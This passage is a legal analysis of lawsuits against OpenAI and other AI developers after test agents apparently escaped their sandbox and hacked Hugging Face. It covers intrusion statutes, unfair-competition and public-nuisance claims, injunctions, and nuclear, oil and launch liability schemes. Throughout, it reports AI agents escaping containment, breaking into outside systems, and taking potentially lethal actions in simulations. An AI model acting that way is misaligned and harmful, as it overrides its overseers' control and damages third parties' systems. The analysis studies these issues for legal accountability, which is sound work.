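The allegation about OpenAI's staff is more conventional, but it needs better evidence than the public has seen. In *Global-Tech v SEB* (2011), the US Supreme Court defined a wilfully blind defendant as one who believes that a fact is highly probable and deliberately avoids learning it. Recklessness is not enough. The people who let the test continue on 27 June had looked at a warning and apparently misjudged it. The responders in July took the compromised software offline and applied fixes, which does not look like deliberate avoidance. LASST would have a stronger case if internal messages showed that someone suspected the agents could still get out on 7 July and chose not to check.

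Different people at OpenAI also knew different things. In *United States v Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court let a jury add together what a bank's employees knew. Other courts have been reluctant to find a guilty state of mind by combining several innocent ones.

Even if LASST wins, the injunction it wants might not prevent another escape. It would bar OpenAI from "knowingly accessing or causing to be accessed" computers without authorization, which requires the same mental element as section 502. If agents broke into another company and nobody at OpenAI knew, OpenAI could argue that it had obeyed the order. LASST also wants changes to OpenAI's development practices, a request that The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face* also reports. An order requiring such changes would do more. For example, a judge could forbid OpenAI from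 running hacking tests on any network with a route to the internet, and a breach of that order would be much easier to prove.

### Suing without having been hacked

LASST could not sue directly under section 502, which gives that right to the owner or lessee of the affected computers or data. It relies instead on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices. Plaintiffs can treat a violation of almost any other law as an unlawful business practice. In *Stop Youth Addiction v Lucky Stores* (1998), for example, California's highest court let a private company sue a supermarket chain under the Unfair Competition Law for allegedly selling cigarettes to minors, even though the criminal ban on such sales gave the company no right to sue.

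Private plaintiffs can get injunctions under the Unfair Competition Law and recover money the defendant took from them, but they can't get damages. This makes the law useful to campaigners who want to change a company's behaviour. Another group of nonprofits is using it to seek a halt to frontier AI development, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*.

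In 1998 a plaintiff could sue without having suffered any loss. California's voters changed that in 2004, and a private plaintiff must now have "lost money or property" as a result of the unfair practice. LASST says that the attack forced it to "divert resources from its normal activities" to educate regulators and the public. OpenAI could answer that LASST chose to do that work and would have paid its staff anyway.

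California's highest court largely rejected that answer in *California Medical Association v Aetna* (2023). The association, which represents doctors, challenged an insurer's policy on referrals to out-of-network doctors. It had lost no money to the insurer, but its staff had spent at least 200 hours responding to the policy, including by advising doctors. The court held that staff time is valuable and that losing it can be enough for an organisation to sue. The organisation must have been pursuing a genuine, existing mission that the practice threatened, and it can't count time spent on the lawsuit or preparing for it.

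Diverted staff time can count as lost money or property, but LASST still has to prove that its own time qualifies. Making AI safer was already its mission before July, but the exclusion for litigation is a bigger problem because LASST is a law group. OpenAI will want to see what LASST's staff were doing between the July disclosure and the September complaint. OpenAI can also argue that LASST normally explains the dangers of AI to regulators, so the attack did not divert staff from other work. LASST's best evidence would be records of specific projects it postponed.

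Suing in state court helps LASST because the federal rules on standing do not bind California's courts. In *FDA v Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that an organisation cannot gain the right to sue in federal court simply by spending money to oppose a defendant's actions.

If LASST can sue but cannot prove that anyone at OpenAI knew, it can still rely on the ban on "unfair" practices. It argues that making outsiders bear the consequences of OpenAI's unsafe decisions is unfair in itself. California's appeals courts disagree about what "unfair" means when the plaintiff is not a competitor. Some weigh the practice's harm against its usefulness, which would let LASST argue about the design of the tests much as it would in a negligence case. Others require the plaintiff to show that the practice violates an existing legislative policy. LASST would probably cite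 section 502 for that policy, and OpenAI would reply that the legislature chose to punish only people who act knowingly.

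## Public nuisance suits and injunctions against further development

People can sue for damages only after they have been harmed. Several states and nonprofits argue that this is too late for frontier AI, because the worst accidents could be irreversible and would cost more than any developer could pay. They want courts to order safer testing, or to stop development altogether, before such an accident happens. *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI*, one group's press release republished by the Orlando Advocate, quotes the group's lawyer Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey, as asking the court to intervene before the risks "cause devastating and irreversible harm". The California Attorney General argues more modestly that businesses and the public should not have to pay to protect themselves from AI companies' unsafe experiments.

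Most of these suits combine consumer-protection law with public nuisance, a doctrine governments have traditionally used against blocked roads and polluted rivers. Neither normally requires proof that anyone at the developer intended a break-in, which is the hardest thing to prove under the computer-intrusion statutes.

### What California counts as a public nuisance

California's Civil Code definition of a nuisance includes anything that injures health or interferes with the comfortable enjoyment of life or property. A nuisance is public if it affects a whole community or a considerable number of people at once. In *People ex rel. Gallo v Acuna* (1997), a case about a street gang that had taken over four blocks of San Jose, the California Supreme Court added that the interference must be both substantial and unreasonable. Interference is substantial if it does significant harm by the standards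 of ordinary people, and unreasonable if the harm outweighs the social value of the conduct.

The court in *Acuna* let the city forbid gang members to appear together in public in the neighbourhood, although this is normally lawful. The ruling helps plaintiffs in AI cases, since training and testing a model are normally lawful too.

The government must also show that the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in causing the nuisance. If it succeeds, the court can order abatement, which means removing the hazard at the defendant's expense. Abatement addresses the remaining danger, whereas damages compensate people for losses they have already suffered. Private plaintiffs can bring a public nuisance claim only if they have suffered an injury different in kind from the general public's.

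OpenAI could argue that breaking into one company's servers violates only that company's private rights. California answers that the danger extends to "any product or service that relies on a computer system or internet connection". That claim is broad given the incidents' modest known losses, but the number of people a nuisance affects matters under the Civil Code, and the list of affected systems has grown since July. When the court weighs harm against social value, the state will have to show only that testing AI models this carelessly was worthless, not that all testing of them is.

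### Lead paint and opioids

In *People v ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court held three companies liable for lead paint in old houses, decades after they had lawfully sold it. The companies had promoted lead paint for indoor use even though they knew it was dangerous to children. They were liable even though they no longer controlled the paint, because they had helped create the hazard. The court upheld a fund to make the houses safe but limited it to houses built before 1951, because it found too little evidence that the companies had promoted indoor lead paint after that. The companies settled for $305 million in 2019.

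Oklahoma's highest court took a much narrower view of public nuisance in *State v Johnson & Johnson* (2021). A trial judge had ordered the company to pay $465 million towards addressing the state's opioid crisis because of its misleading marketing. The higher court reversed the judgment, holding that public nuisance in Oklahoma covered criminal conduct and interference with property, not the sale of lawful products. It reasoned that a manufacturer cannot control a product after selling it, and that extending nuisance law to products could make manufacturers liable for them forever. It also thought that elected lawmakers should decide how to respond to the opioid crisis.

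The broader doctrine has limits even in California. In the same month as the Oklahoma ruling, a trial judge in Orange County rejected a nuisance claim by several local governments against opioid makers because the governments had not shown that misleading marketing led doctors to write medically inappropriate prescriptions.

The July attack resembles a traditional nuisance more than lead paint or opioids do. OpenAI ran the agents on its own machines, so what escaped was closer to smoke from a factory than to a product in a customer's house. Oklahoma's concern that manufacturers lose control of a product once they sell it would not apply. That concern fits other states' claims about ChatGPT better, though OpenAI can change or withdraw a chatbot that runs on its own servers, while a drug company cannot change a pill someone has swallowed.

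### California v OpenAI

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued two OpenAI entities in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI* calls this the first suit by a state specifically over the alleged cyberattacks. Bonta claims that unsafe development and testing made OpenAI a public nuisance, and that the company violated the Unfair Competition Law by misleading people about its safety practices.

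California alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its internal policies and ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped before the July attack. It also alleges that OpenAI refused to give investigators detailed information about all the incidents it knew of, and instead handed over public material and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. Bonta calls the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". That figure refers to cases in which OpenAI reported losing control of agents during testing, not confirmed cyberattacks, as International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out.

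The claim about misleading statements may be easier to prove. The state says OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. Under the Unfair Competition Law, the state has to show that such statements were likely to deceive people, but not that any customer relied on them. A court could compare a promise of constant oversight with what happened on 27 June, when staff let the test run continue, whereas a promise to take safety seriously would probably be too vague to be false.

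California wants penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the violations were 80 losses of control, the two named defendants would together owe only $400,000. But courts can count misleading communications as the violations instead. In a 2022 case about pelvic mesh implants, a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson, at $1,250 per violation. The state also asks for OpenAI's profits from the alleged misconduct and for an order to change how the company works, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

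OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the suit appears to single out OpenAI for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He said the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from instructions. International Business Times UK reported after the filing that no court had ruled on whether OpenAI had broken the law or created a nuisance.

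### Florida and the eight states

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026, after prosecutors reviewed ChatGPT's conversations with the man accused of a mass shooting at Florida State University. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally* describes ten counts, including negligence, product liability and public nuisance. EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* identifies the alleged nuisance as the marketing and distribution of ChatGPT in Florida.

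On 28 September, Florida asked for a temporary injunction against OpenAI. WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026) reports that the injunction would forbid the company to develop any AI model, not only chatbots, without guardrails and approval from an independent third party. Florida's lawyers quoted calls by Altman and others for government action and concluded that OpenAI had "asked the government to tie them to the mast".

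OpenAI had already paused training of its most capable models three days earlier. Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI* reports that Pusateri responded that the company would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards, and that it wanted rules for "the entire AI industry — not just one company". A voluntary pause can weaken the case for an injunction, since courts usually require a real chance that the conduct will happen again. It weakens the case less when the company says it intends to resume once it decides it is ready.

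The mismatch between the lawsuit and the order is a bigger problem for Florida. In *De Beers v United States* (1945), the US Supreme Court held that a temporary injunction should not deal with matters outside the lawsuit. A Florida judge would not have to follow that case, because it concerned federal courts, but might well ask why a suit about ChatGPT's harm to users should stop the training of models that nobody in Florida has used.

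Florida argues that to get an injunction under its consumer-protection law, it needs to show only a "clear legal right" to one, which it would do by proving that it is likely to win. But Tom's Hardware notes that such an injunction is effective "throughout the state", while OpenAI is based in San Francisco. The company tried to move the case to federal court, but Judge Aileen Cannon sent it back to state court. Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech*, a later account of the state's campaign, mentions the injunction motion but no ruling on it.

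Eight more states sued OpenAI in their own courts on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They share lawyers, and *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) found large identical passages in their complaints. The states mainly allege that OpenAI called its products safe when they were harmful, especially to children. They also cite agents that commit computer crimes, and Iowa has a separate claim about testing such agents. In August, Iowa led 15 states in complaining that OpenAI had failed to check that its test environment was isolated (Iowa Attorney General, *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face*, 2026).

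Eight states suing OpenAI want, among other things, to bar it from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values, according to Report's *8 US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users* (2026). Nobody currently knows how to ensure that, so the condition would amount to a ban. It would also be hard to enforce fairly, because an injunction must state clearly what the defendant may not do, and people disagree about what "aligned" and "human values" mean.

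OpenAI replied that it had introduced protections for young users and would keep improving them. Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* quotes Pusateri as saying, "No system is perfect." On 4 December, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) still described the states' claims as allegations.

### A freeze at five companies

The broadest request came on 12 November, when Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and The Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco Superior Court. The four nonprofits want to stop each company from developing or deploying any model more advanced than its best existing one, and from using AI to create more advanced models autonomously, according to Sostav's *Правозащитники потребовали через суд остановить разработку продвинутого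 ИИ*.

The nonprofits allege that the companies know they cannot reliably control their systems. They cite recent break-ins by AI agents and a 2025 Anthropic study in which most of the models tested took potentially lethal actions in simulations. To argue that damages would not be an adequate remedy, they also cite Anthropic's warning to investors that its insurance may not cover a catastrophic AI incident.

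Platkin says the companies are causing a public nuisance, but the nonprofits are suing under the Unfair Competition Law, so they first have to show that the companies' practices cost them money or property. The five companies did not immediately respond to a request for comment from CBS News (*Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*).

### How likely a feared harm has to be

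Courts can stop a nuisance before it hurts anyone, but they require more than fear of harm. In *Village of Wilsonville v SCA Services* (1981), a company was burying toxic chemicals above an abandoned coal mine in Illinois, with permits from the state. Experts testified that the ground could subside and release the chemicals, some of which could explode. The state's highest court ordered the company to close the site and dig up the waste because serious harm was highly probable. One judge wrote separately that a lower probability should be enough when the possible harm is severe.

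AI developers would prefer as precedent the litigation over the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva. Two men asked a federal court in Hawaii to halt American participation in the project because they feared the machine might create a black hole that would destroy the Earth. In 2010 the Ninth Circuit ruled against them, partly because fear of a disaster, however large, did not entitle them to sue in federal court without evidence that it might happen.

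*Reserve Mining v EPA* (1975) falls between these cases. It concerned a company that dumped waste containing asbestos-like fibres into Lake Superior, the source of Duluth's drinking water. A trial judge ordered the plant to close immediately. The appeals court agreed that the fibres were a reasonable medical concern but found no proof of imminent harm, so it let the plant stay open and gave the company time to find another way to dispose of the waste.

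The evidence about escaping agents is much better than the evidence about black holes. Agents have repeatedly escaped their test environments and entered other people's systems, so California can argue that more escapes are likely, not just possible. But the nonprofits have to extrapolate from these break-ins to human extinction, which nobody can observe beforehand. They would answer that waiting for proof therefore makes no sense.

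Before a trial, a court also has to consider which mistake would be worse. Judge Posner expressed this as a formula in *American Hospital Supply v Hospital Products* (1986). A court should grant a temporary injunction if:

P × Hp > (1 − P) × Hd

A court should grant an injunction before trial if the harm to the plaintiff from wrongly refusing it, multiplied by the chance that the plaintiff will win, is greater than the harm to the defendant from wrongly granting it, multiplied by the chance that the plaintiff will lose. Suppose California has a 60% chance of winning and asks that OpenAI run its hacking tests only on machines with no route to the internet. The order would cost OpenAI $20 million, and another escape before trial would do an expected $100 million of harm. The court should grant the order, because 60% of $100 million is $60 million and 40% of $20 million is only $8 million.

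Now suppose the nonprofits have a 10% chance of winning and a freeze would cost the five companies $50 billion before trial. The right side is $45 billion, so the expected harm without a freeze has to exceed $450 billion. If a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, the chance that it would happen before trial and that the freeze would prevent it has to exceed 0.45%. No judge could say with any confidence whether the true chance is higher or lower.

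Courts also require that the harm be likely, which keeps the formula from justifying an injunction over any tiny chance of a vast loss. In *Winter v Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), which concerned naval sonar and whales, the US Supreme Court said that a mere possibility of irreparable harm is not enough. California's courts have their own test, but they also require evidence of a real threat.

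California has an advantage over the nonprofits. Under *IT Corp. v County of Imperial* (1983), if a government sues under a law that specifically allows injunctions and shows that it will probably win, the court presumes that the danger to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. The defendant can then try to show that the order would do it grave or irreparable harm. OpenAI would certainly claim such harm from an order to freeze development, but it could hardly do so if the order only required a better sandbox.

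A freeze would also affect many people outside the case. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) cites a report that AI attracted $366 billion of venture capital to California in 2026, about half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, and says the money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. OpenAI argues that broad access to AI helps society build defences against it, much as better roads and seat belts made cars safer without a ban on driving.

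Earlier requests for injunctions against AI companies have mostly failed for lack of proof of harm. In March 2025, a federal judge declined to stop Anthropic from training models on song lyrics because the music publishers had not shown that it was likely to harm them, according to Barry Sookman's *AI copyright litigation recent legal developments* (2025). In the same month, another judge denied Elon Musk's request to block OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company. Business Insider's *Musk v Altman* reports that she had called such relief "extraordinary" and "rarely granted" at the hearing. But those plaintiffs feared for their businesses, and a court may be more willing to grant an injunction when the danger is to the public.

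### The defendants' own warnings

Many of the most alarming statements in these cases come from the defendants, and American courts generally allow plaintiffs to use a party's own words against it. The nonprofits cite Amodei's suggestion in 2025 of a 25% chance of a disastrous outcome. Florida quotes Paul Christiano, a new member of OpenAI's board, who warned in September that people might very soon permanently and disastrously lose control of AI. He added that OpenAI was not on course to reduce that danger to an acceptable level, according to Tom's Hardware.

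Some of these statements are more useful than others. Altman's 2015 remark that AI will probably lead to the end of the world continues with a joke about the great companies there will be in the meantime. Courthouse News reported this in its account of an earlier class action, which used the remark to ask for a temporary freeze. Amodei's 25% is a personal estimate and is not specific to any one company's models. Christiano's warning is stronger evidence because it concerns his own company and the near future. But a judge would probably learn more from OpenAI's incident reports than from anyone's prediction.

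Florida calls its motion "a rare request for an injunction where the Defendants themselves have publicly endorsed it", according to Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development*. This overstates what Altman said, since he has called for rules that would also bind his competitors. The warnings also complicate the deception claims, because a company that has said for years that AI could end the world can argue that it did not hide the danger. The states can answer that a general warning about AI does not correct a false statement about how carefully the company monitors its own tests.

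Using executives' warnings against their companies in court might teach executives to keep quiet. The plaintiffs can reply that silence is also risky, because a company that conceals a known danger is easier to sue for deception. The threat of such suits would deter lies about specific incidents more than it would encourage executives to share their private estimates of the risk of catastrophe.

### Judges, legislatures and Washington

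An order to develop AI "safely" would repeatedly draw judges into technical disputes they aren't trained to resolve. An order against developing more capable models would also require technical judgment. If a new model were better at chemistry than the last one but worse at hacking, the court would have to decide whether it was "more capable".

The plaintiffs can point out that courts have supervised research before. In *Foundation on Economic Trends v Heckler* (1985), a federal appeals court stopped a field test of genetically engineered bacteria until the government had properly assessed the environmental risks, and the judges did not have to design the experiment. A court could similarly appoint an expert to inspect OpenAI's sandboxes, or forbid hacking tests on connected networks. But Congress had already required the assessment in the bacteria case, while Florida's order would leave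 the third party to decide what counts as safe enough without a statute to guide it.

Developers could object that legislatures should decide whether to halt AI development. In *American Electric Power v Connecticut* (2011), several states asked the federal courts to cap power companies' greenhouse gas emissions as a public nuisance. The US Supreme Court refused because Congress had given that job to the Environmental Protection Agency, which had expertise that judges lacked. Developers could add that California has already passed a law on the most advanced AI models, and that it does not halt their development.

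But no federal agency licenses frontier models, so the courts have no comparable scheme to defer to. California's nuisance law is a statute that exempts only what another statute expressly authorises, and no statute authorises AI agents to break into other companies. Anthropic has proposed a federal bill that, according to Sostav, would allow limits on models that pose a foreseeable and immediate threat of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing over $1 billion in damage. Until Congress passes something like it, the plaintiffs can say that if the courts refuse to act, nobody will oversee these models. This is a good argument for an order about testing but a weaker one for a freeze on development, which would amount to a national policy on AI.

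The federal government may try to override state law. Hindustan Times reports that an executive order Donald Trump signed in December 2025 calls for a "minimally burdensome national standard—not 50 discordant state ones". An executive order cannot by itself displace a state's nuisance law, so states can continue to apply theirs until Congress acts. The wording of any federal statute would determine whether old rules of tort law survived along with new rules for AI.

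Even without a federal statute, the Constitution limits how far a state can control business in other states. In *National Pork Producers v Ross* (2023), the US Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from cruelly confined pigs, although most of the farmers were in other states. Florida could use that case to defend restrictions on ChatGPT in Florida, but would find it harder to defend a ban on training in California. Bonta, as California's attorney general, does not face the same problem there.

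### Free speech

Developers are already using the First Amendment in related cases. xAI sued Colorado in April 2026 over a law against discrimination by AI systems, arguing that the law would limit its freedom of speech by forcing it to change how it trains its model Grok. The Justice Department intervened in the case, and a judge barred Colorado from enforcing the law until the court had ruled on xAI's request for an injunction, according to Faegre Drinker (2026). OpenAI has also used a free-speech defence in lawsuits over the Florida State University shooting. A victim's widow replies that the First Amendment does not protect the company's conduct, according to *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* (Capriel, 2026).

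California's claim about testing should largely avoid the free-speech defence, because it concerns break-ins rather than a model's statements. A freeze on development is more vulnerable, because courts have treated computer code as expression and are especially suspicious of orders that forbid expression in advance. The nonprofits could answer that they want to stop the creation of a dangerous machine, regardless of its output. That answer would be weaker if the order also stopped a developer from publishing research.

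The states' claims about safety statements concern speech directly, but the First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial speech. In *Kasky v Nike* (2002), California's highest court allowed a suit under the Unfair Competition Law over Nike's public statements about conditions in its suppliers' factories. Nike said it was taking part in a public debate, but the court treated the statements as commercial speech because the company was describing its own operations to potential customers. OpenAI's descriptions of its own monitoring look similar to Nike's statements, unlike its predictions about the future of AI.

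### Rivals outside the case

An injunction binds only the defendants and those who act with them. California's suit would leave OpenAI's competitors free to continue, and the nonprofits' suit would not stop a Chinese developer or any other company it does not name. OpenAI's complaint about being singled out is a weak legal defence, since a factory cannot keep polluting a river just because another factory does, but it affects whether an order would do any good.

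An order against one company helps prevent accidents in testing even if no other company changes its practices. If OpenAI's agents cannot reach the internet, they cannot break into Hugging Face. Such an order does less to reduce the danger from a race towards more capable models, because a rival that keeps going may build the same system a few months later. The nonprofits partly address this by suing five companies at once, but a judge would still have to consider whether a freeze would prevent a catastrophe or only lead to a different developer causing it.

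A court order might also stop all the companies at once, which they cannot safely agree to do themselves. After several AI executives publicly supported a slowdown in September, four subscribers to AI services filed a proposed class action alleging that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business had made an illegal agreement to restrain competition. The subscribers do not object to a company slowing down on its own, according to The Korea Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), but AI employees had complained in July of "intense competitive pressure" against doing so. An injunction that a judge imposed on all the defendants after a trial would not be an agreement between rivals, although a settlement in which they promised one another to stop might be.

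## How the law pays for accidents in nuclear power, oil, spaceflight and other dangerous industries

Legislatures have often let dangerous industries operate and decided in advance who would pay for accidents, and have seldom shut an industry down. Judges extended strict liability to blasting and wild animals one case at a time, but nuclear power, oil, spaceflight, vaccines and guns each have their own statute. Several proposals for AI copy these statutes, especially the one on nuclear power. The statutes differ in whether the victim has to prove fault, how much the company can owe, how much insurance it must carry and who pays when that money runs out.

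### Nuclear power in the United States

American utilities largely refused to build nuclear plants without affordable insurance, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025). Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which caps the industry's liability for a single accident and requires it to have enough money available to cover that amount.

The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes two layers of cover for nuclear accidents. Each plant must carry the most liability insurance it can buy, currently $500 million per site. If the damage to the public exceeds that, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme share the excess equally, up to about $158 million per reactor, and a 5% surcharge can raise this to $165.9 million. The two layers total about $16.3 billion. Congress would have to decide whether to pay for anything above that,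 and the Act doesn't say where the money would come from.

Owners pay into the second layer only after an accident, and no more than $24.7 million a year for each reactor, so collecting the full amount would take nearly seven years. The arrangement gives every owner a reason to worry about how other companies run their plants.

After a severe release of radiation, the plant's owner has to give up most of its legal defences, so victims don't need to prove that anyone was careless. The owner also takes on the liability of everyone else involved, which lawyers call channelling. If a faulty valve caused the accident, victims can collect from the owner's cover without working out whether the valve's maker was to blame.

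The largest test so far was the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. Insurers had $140 million available, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. They advanced living expenses to evacuated families and reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages. Claims and litigation cost about $71 million in total, and the last lawsuit ended in 2003. No American accident has reached the second layer.

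People who said the radiation had made them ill did less well. About 2,000 sued, and the court rejected the first ten cases it heard because the plaintiffs had no acceptable evidence of a large enough dose. Regulators had decided that the release was not severe enough to remove the owner's defences, but removing them would not have helped the plaintiffs much, since they would still have had to prove causation.

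### The nuclear conventions and Fukushima

Many other countries follow the Paris Convention of 1960 or the Vienna Convention of 1963. Both make the plant's operator liable without fault and exempt everyone else, including the company that built the reactor. Victims normally sue in the country where the accident happened. The operator must have insurance or other financial security up to its liability limit, which each country sets. Under the revised Paris Convention, in force since 2022, the limit must be at least €700 million. The revised Vienna Convention requires about $400 million, and public money can supply up to half.

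No major accident has occurred under either convention. The Soviet Union belonged to neither when a reactor at Chernobyl exploded in 1986, and it paid no compensation to other countries. The United States belongs to a third treaty, the Convention on Supplementary Compensation, but that treaty would add only about $57 million in compensation after an American accident, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

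Japan had joined none of these treaties before the Fukushima disaster of 2011. Its own law also made the operator solely liable, regardless of fault, but set no cap. The operator, Tokyo Electric, had financial security of only about $1.5 billion. Damages to the public have exceeded $90 billion, according to media reports that the Congressional Research Service cites. Unlimited liability got the victims more than a low cap would have, but only because the Japanese government provided money to keep the company in business so it could pay them.

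### Oil spills

Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act in 1990, a year after the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska. Under the Act, the company that holds the lease for an offshore well is usually liable for a spill whether or not it was careless. It must pay the whole cost of removing the oil, but its liability for other damages is capped. In 2023 the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management raised the cap from $137,659,500 to $167,806,900 to keep up with inflation. Any increase beyond inflation would need new legislation (*BOEM Adjusts Limit of Liability for Oil Spills in Federal Waters*, 2023).

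Most offshore operators must show that they could pay between $35 million and $150 million, through insurance or other means. If the company doesn't pay a claim, the victim can claim from a trust fund financed mainly by a tax on oil. The company loses its liability cap if the spill resulted from gross negligence, wilful misconduct or a breach of federal safety rules, even if a contractor was to blame.

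The Act also covers some losses that ordinary tort law often excludes. A hotel can claim lost profits when oil on a nearby beach drives away its guests, even if no oil touched the hotel. A similar provision for AI would spare a company like Hugging Face the dispute over whether it can recover purely financial losses.

In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers, and BP's well leaked into the Gulf of Mexico for 87 days. The liability cap was then $75 million, but BP waived it and promised $20 billion for claims and other costs. In 2014 a federal judge found BP grossly negligent, so the cap would not have applied anyway. By early 2018 the company put its total costs, including fines, at around $65 billion. The victims recovered so much largely because BP could afford to pay. A small company drilling the same well would have gone bankrupt, and people along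 the coast would have borne most of the loss.

### Rocket launches

A company needs a licence from the Federal Aviation Administration to launch a rocket from the United States. For each launch, the agency calculates the "maximum probable loss", which the Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Space Launch and Reentry Regulations* (2025) describes as the greatest loss reasonably expected from injury or property damage. When it estimates harm to outsiders, the agency disregards outcomes less likely than one in ten million. The company must then insure for that amount or show that it could pay. The U.S. Code's *Acquiring United States Government property and services* caps the requirement at $500 million for outsiders' claims and $100 million for damage to government property, or less if insurers will not sell that much coverage at a reasonable price.

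The government can pay outsiders' claims above the required insurance, up to another $1.5 billion in 1989 dollars (about $4 billion today). It will not cover the licensee's wilful misconduct, and it cannot pay unless Congress provides the money. Ground Based Space Matters' *U.S. Space Launch and Reentry “Indemnification”* (2018) notes, for example, that Congress could decline to cover a foreign operator that does more than $1 billion of damage. The licensee is liable, without a cap, for claims above the government's layer.

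American launch law does not make launch companies strictly liable to people on the ground, who must rely on ordinary tort law instead. Governments have a stronger claim against one another, because the 1972 Liability Convention makes a country liable for damage its space objects cause on the ground, whether or not anyone was careless. In 1978, a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor on board scattered debris over northern Canada. Canada claimed about C$6 million, and the Soviet Union paid C$3 million. No licensed American launch is known to have caused losses large enough to reach the government's layer of coverage.

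Congress has also kept this promise temporary. SpaceNews reports that the latest extension runs to September 2028, whereas Congress extended Price-Anderson by 40 years in 2024. A short term lets lawmakers reconsider as insurers learn more about the risk, which would be useful for a technology that changes as fast as AI.

### Vaccines and guns

In the 1980s, lawsuits over the whooping cough vaccine drove several manufacturers out of the American market. Congress responded in 1986 with a no-fault fund, financed by a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease that a vaccine prevents. A person who suffers a listed injury soon after vaccination doesn't have to prove that the vaccine was defective, and the law presumes that it caused the injury. The fund pays medical costs, lost earnings, and up to $250,000 each for pain and suffering and for a death. Someone who rejects its award can still sue,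 but in *Bruesewitz v Wyeth* (2011) the US Supreme Court held that the 1986 law bars claims about a vaccine's design.

The fund has paid out more than $5 billion since it opened in 1988. It has also rejected many claims. In 2009 and 2010 its judges ruled against a series of test cases brought on behalf of about 5,000 families who blamed vaccines for autism, because the evidence did not support the link.

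This approach suits injuries that are each small and similar to one another. A tax on computing could pay for scattered accidents with AI agents in the same way. But a single $50 billion disaster would cost roughly ten times what the vaccine fund has ever paid out.

The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act of 2005 blocks most lawsuits against gun manufacturers and sellers over the criminal misuse of their guns. The industry has no compensation fund, liability cap or compulsory insurance, because in most cases it owes nothing. The exceptions include defective guns and companies that knowingly break laws on sales or marketing. Families of children murdered at Sandy Hook Elementary School used the marketing exception to sue Remington, whose insurers settled for $73 million in 2022. But in 2025 the Supreme Court ruled that the Act barred Mexico's suit against American gun makers.

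A similar shield for AI would protect a developer whose customer used a model to commit a crime, but it would do little for a developer that lost control of its own agents, because no outsider would have misused them.

The main terms of these regimes, all American except for the nuclear conventions, are as follows:

| Industry | Who pays, and whether fault matters | Limit on liability | Required insurance or funds | What comes next |
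|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Plant owner, then all reactor owners; no fault needed after a severe release | About $16.3 billion per accident | $500 million per site, plus up to $165.9 million per reactor after an accident | Congress decides |
| Nuclear power under the conventions | Operator alone, without fault | Varies by country; at least €700 million under the revised Paris Convention | Up to the limit | Public money in some countries |
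| Offshore oil | Usually the leaseholder, without fault | $167.8 million for damages, none for removing oil | Usually $35 million to $150 million | Trust fund financed by a tax on oil |
| Rocket launches | Licensee, under ordinary tort law | None | Up to $500 million for outsiders' claims | Up to about $4 billion from the government, if Congress agrees |
| Childhood vaccines | Fund financed by a tax on doses, without fault | $250,000 for suffering and $250,000 for a death; medical costs uncapped | None | A lawsuit, but not over design |
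| Guns | Usually nobody in the industry, if a criminal misused the gun | Immunity from most suits | None | Nothing |

### A $50 billion loss

Suppose an AI system escapes from a developer's test and disables computers at banks, hospitals and factories across the United States. Repairs cost $5 billion and other losses come to $45 billion. The developer has $20 billion that a court could reach. This scenario is extreme, but insurers have considered a larger one. According to Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, a report led by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) describes a severe AI event with direct losses of around $100 billion.

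The next table applies the dollar limits from the other industries unchanged. It treats repairing computers like removing oil, and assumes that the oil trust fund pays $1 billion, its limit for one spill at the time of Deepwater Horizon. It also assumes that the developer is liable in the first place, which the victims would have to establish under the space rules. Amounts are in billions of dollars:

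| Rules | Developer | Insurers | Industry pool | Public | Victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 0.2 | 0.5 | 15.6 | 0 | 33.7 |
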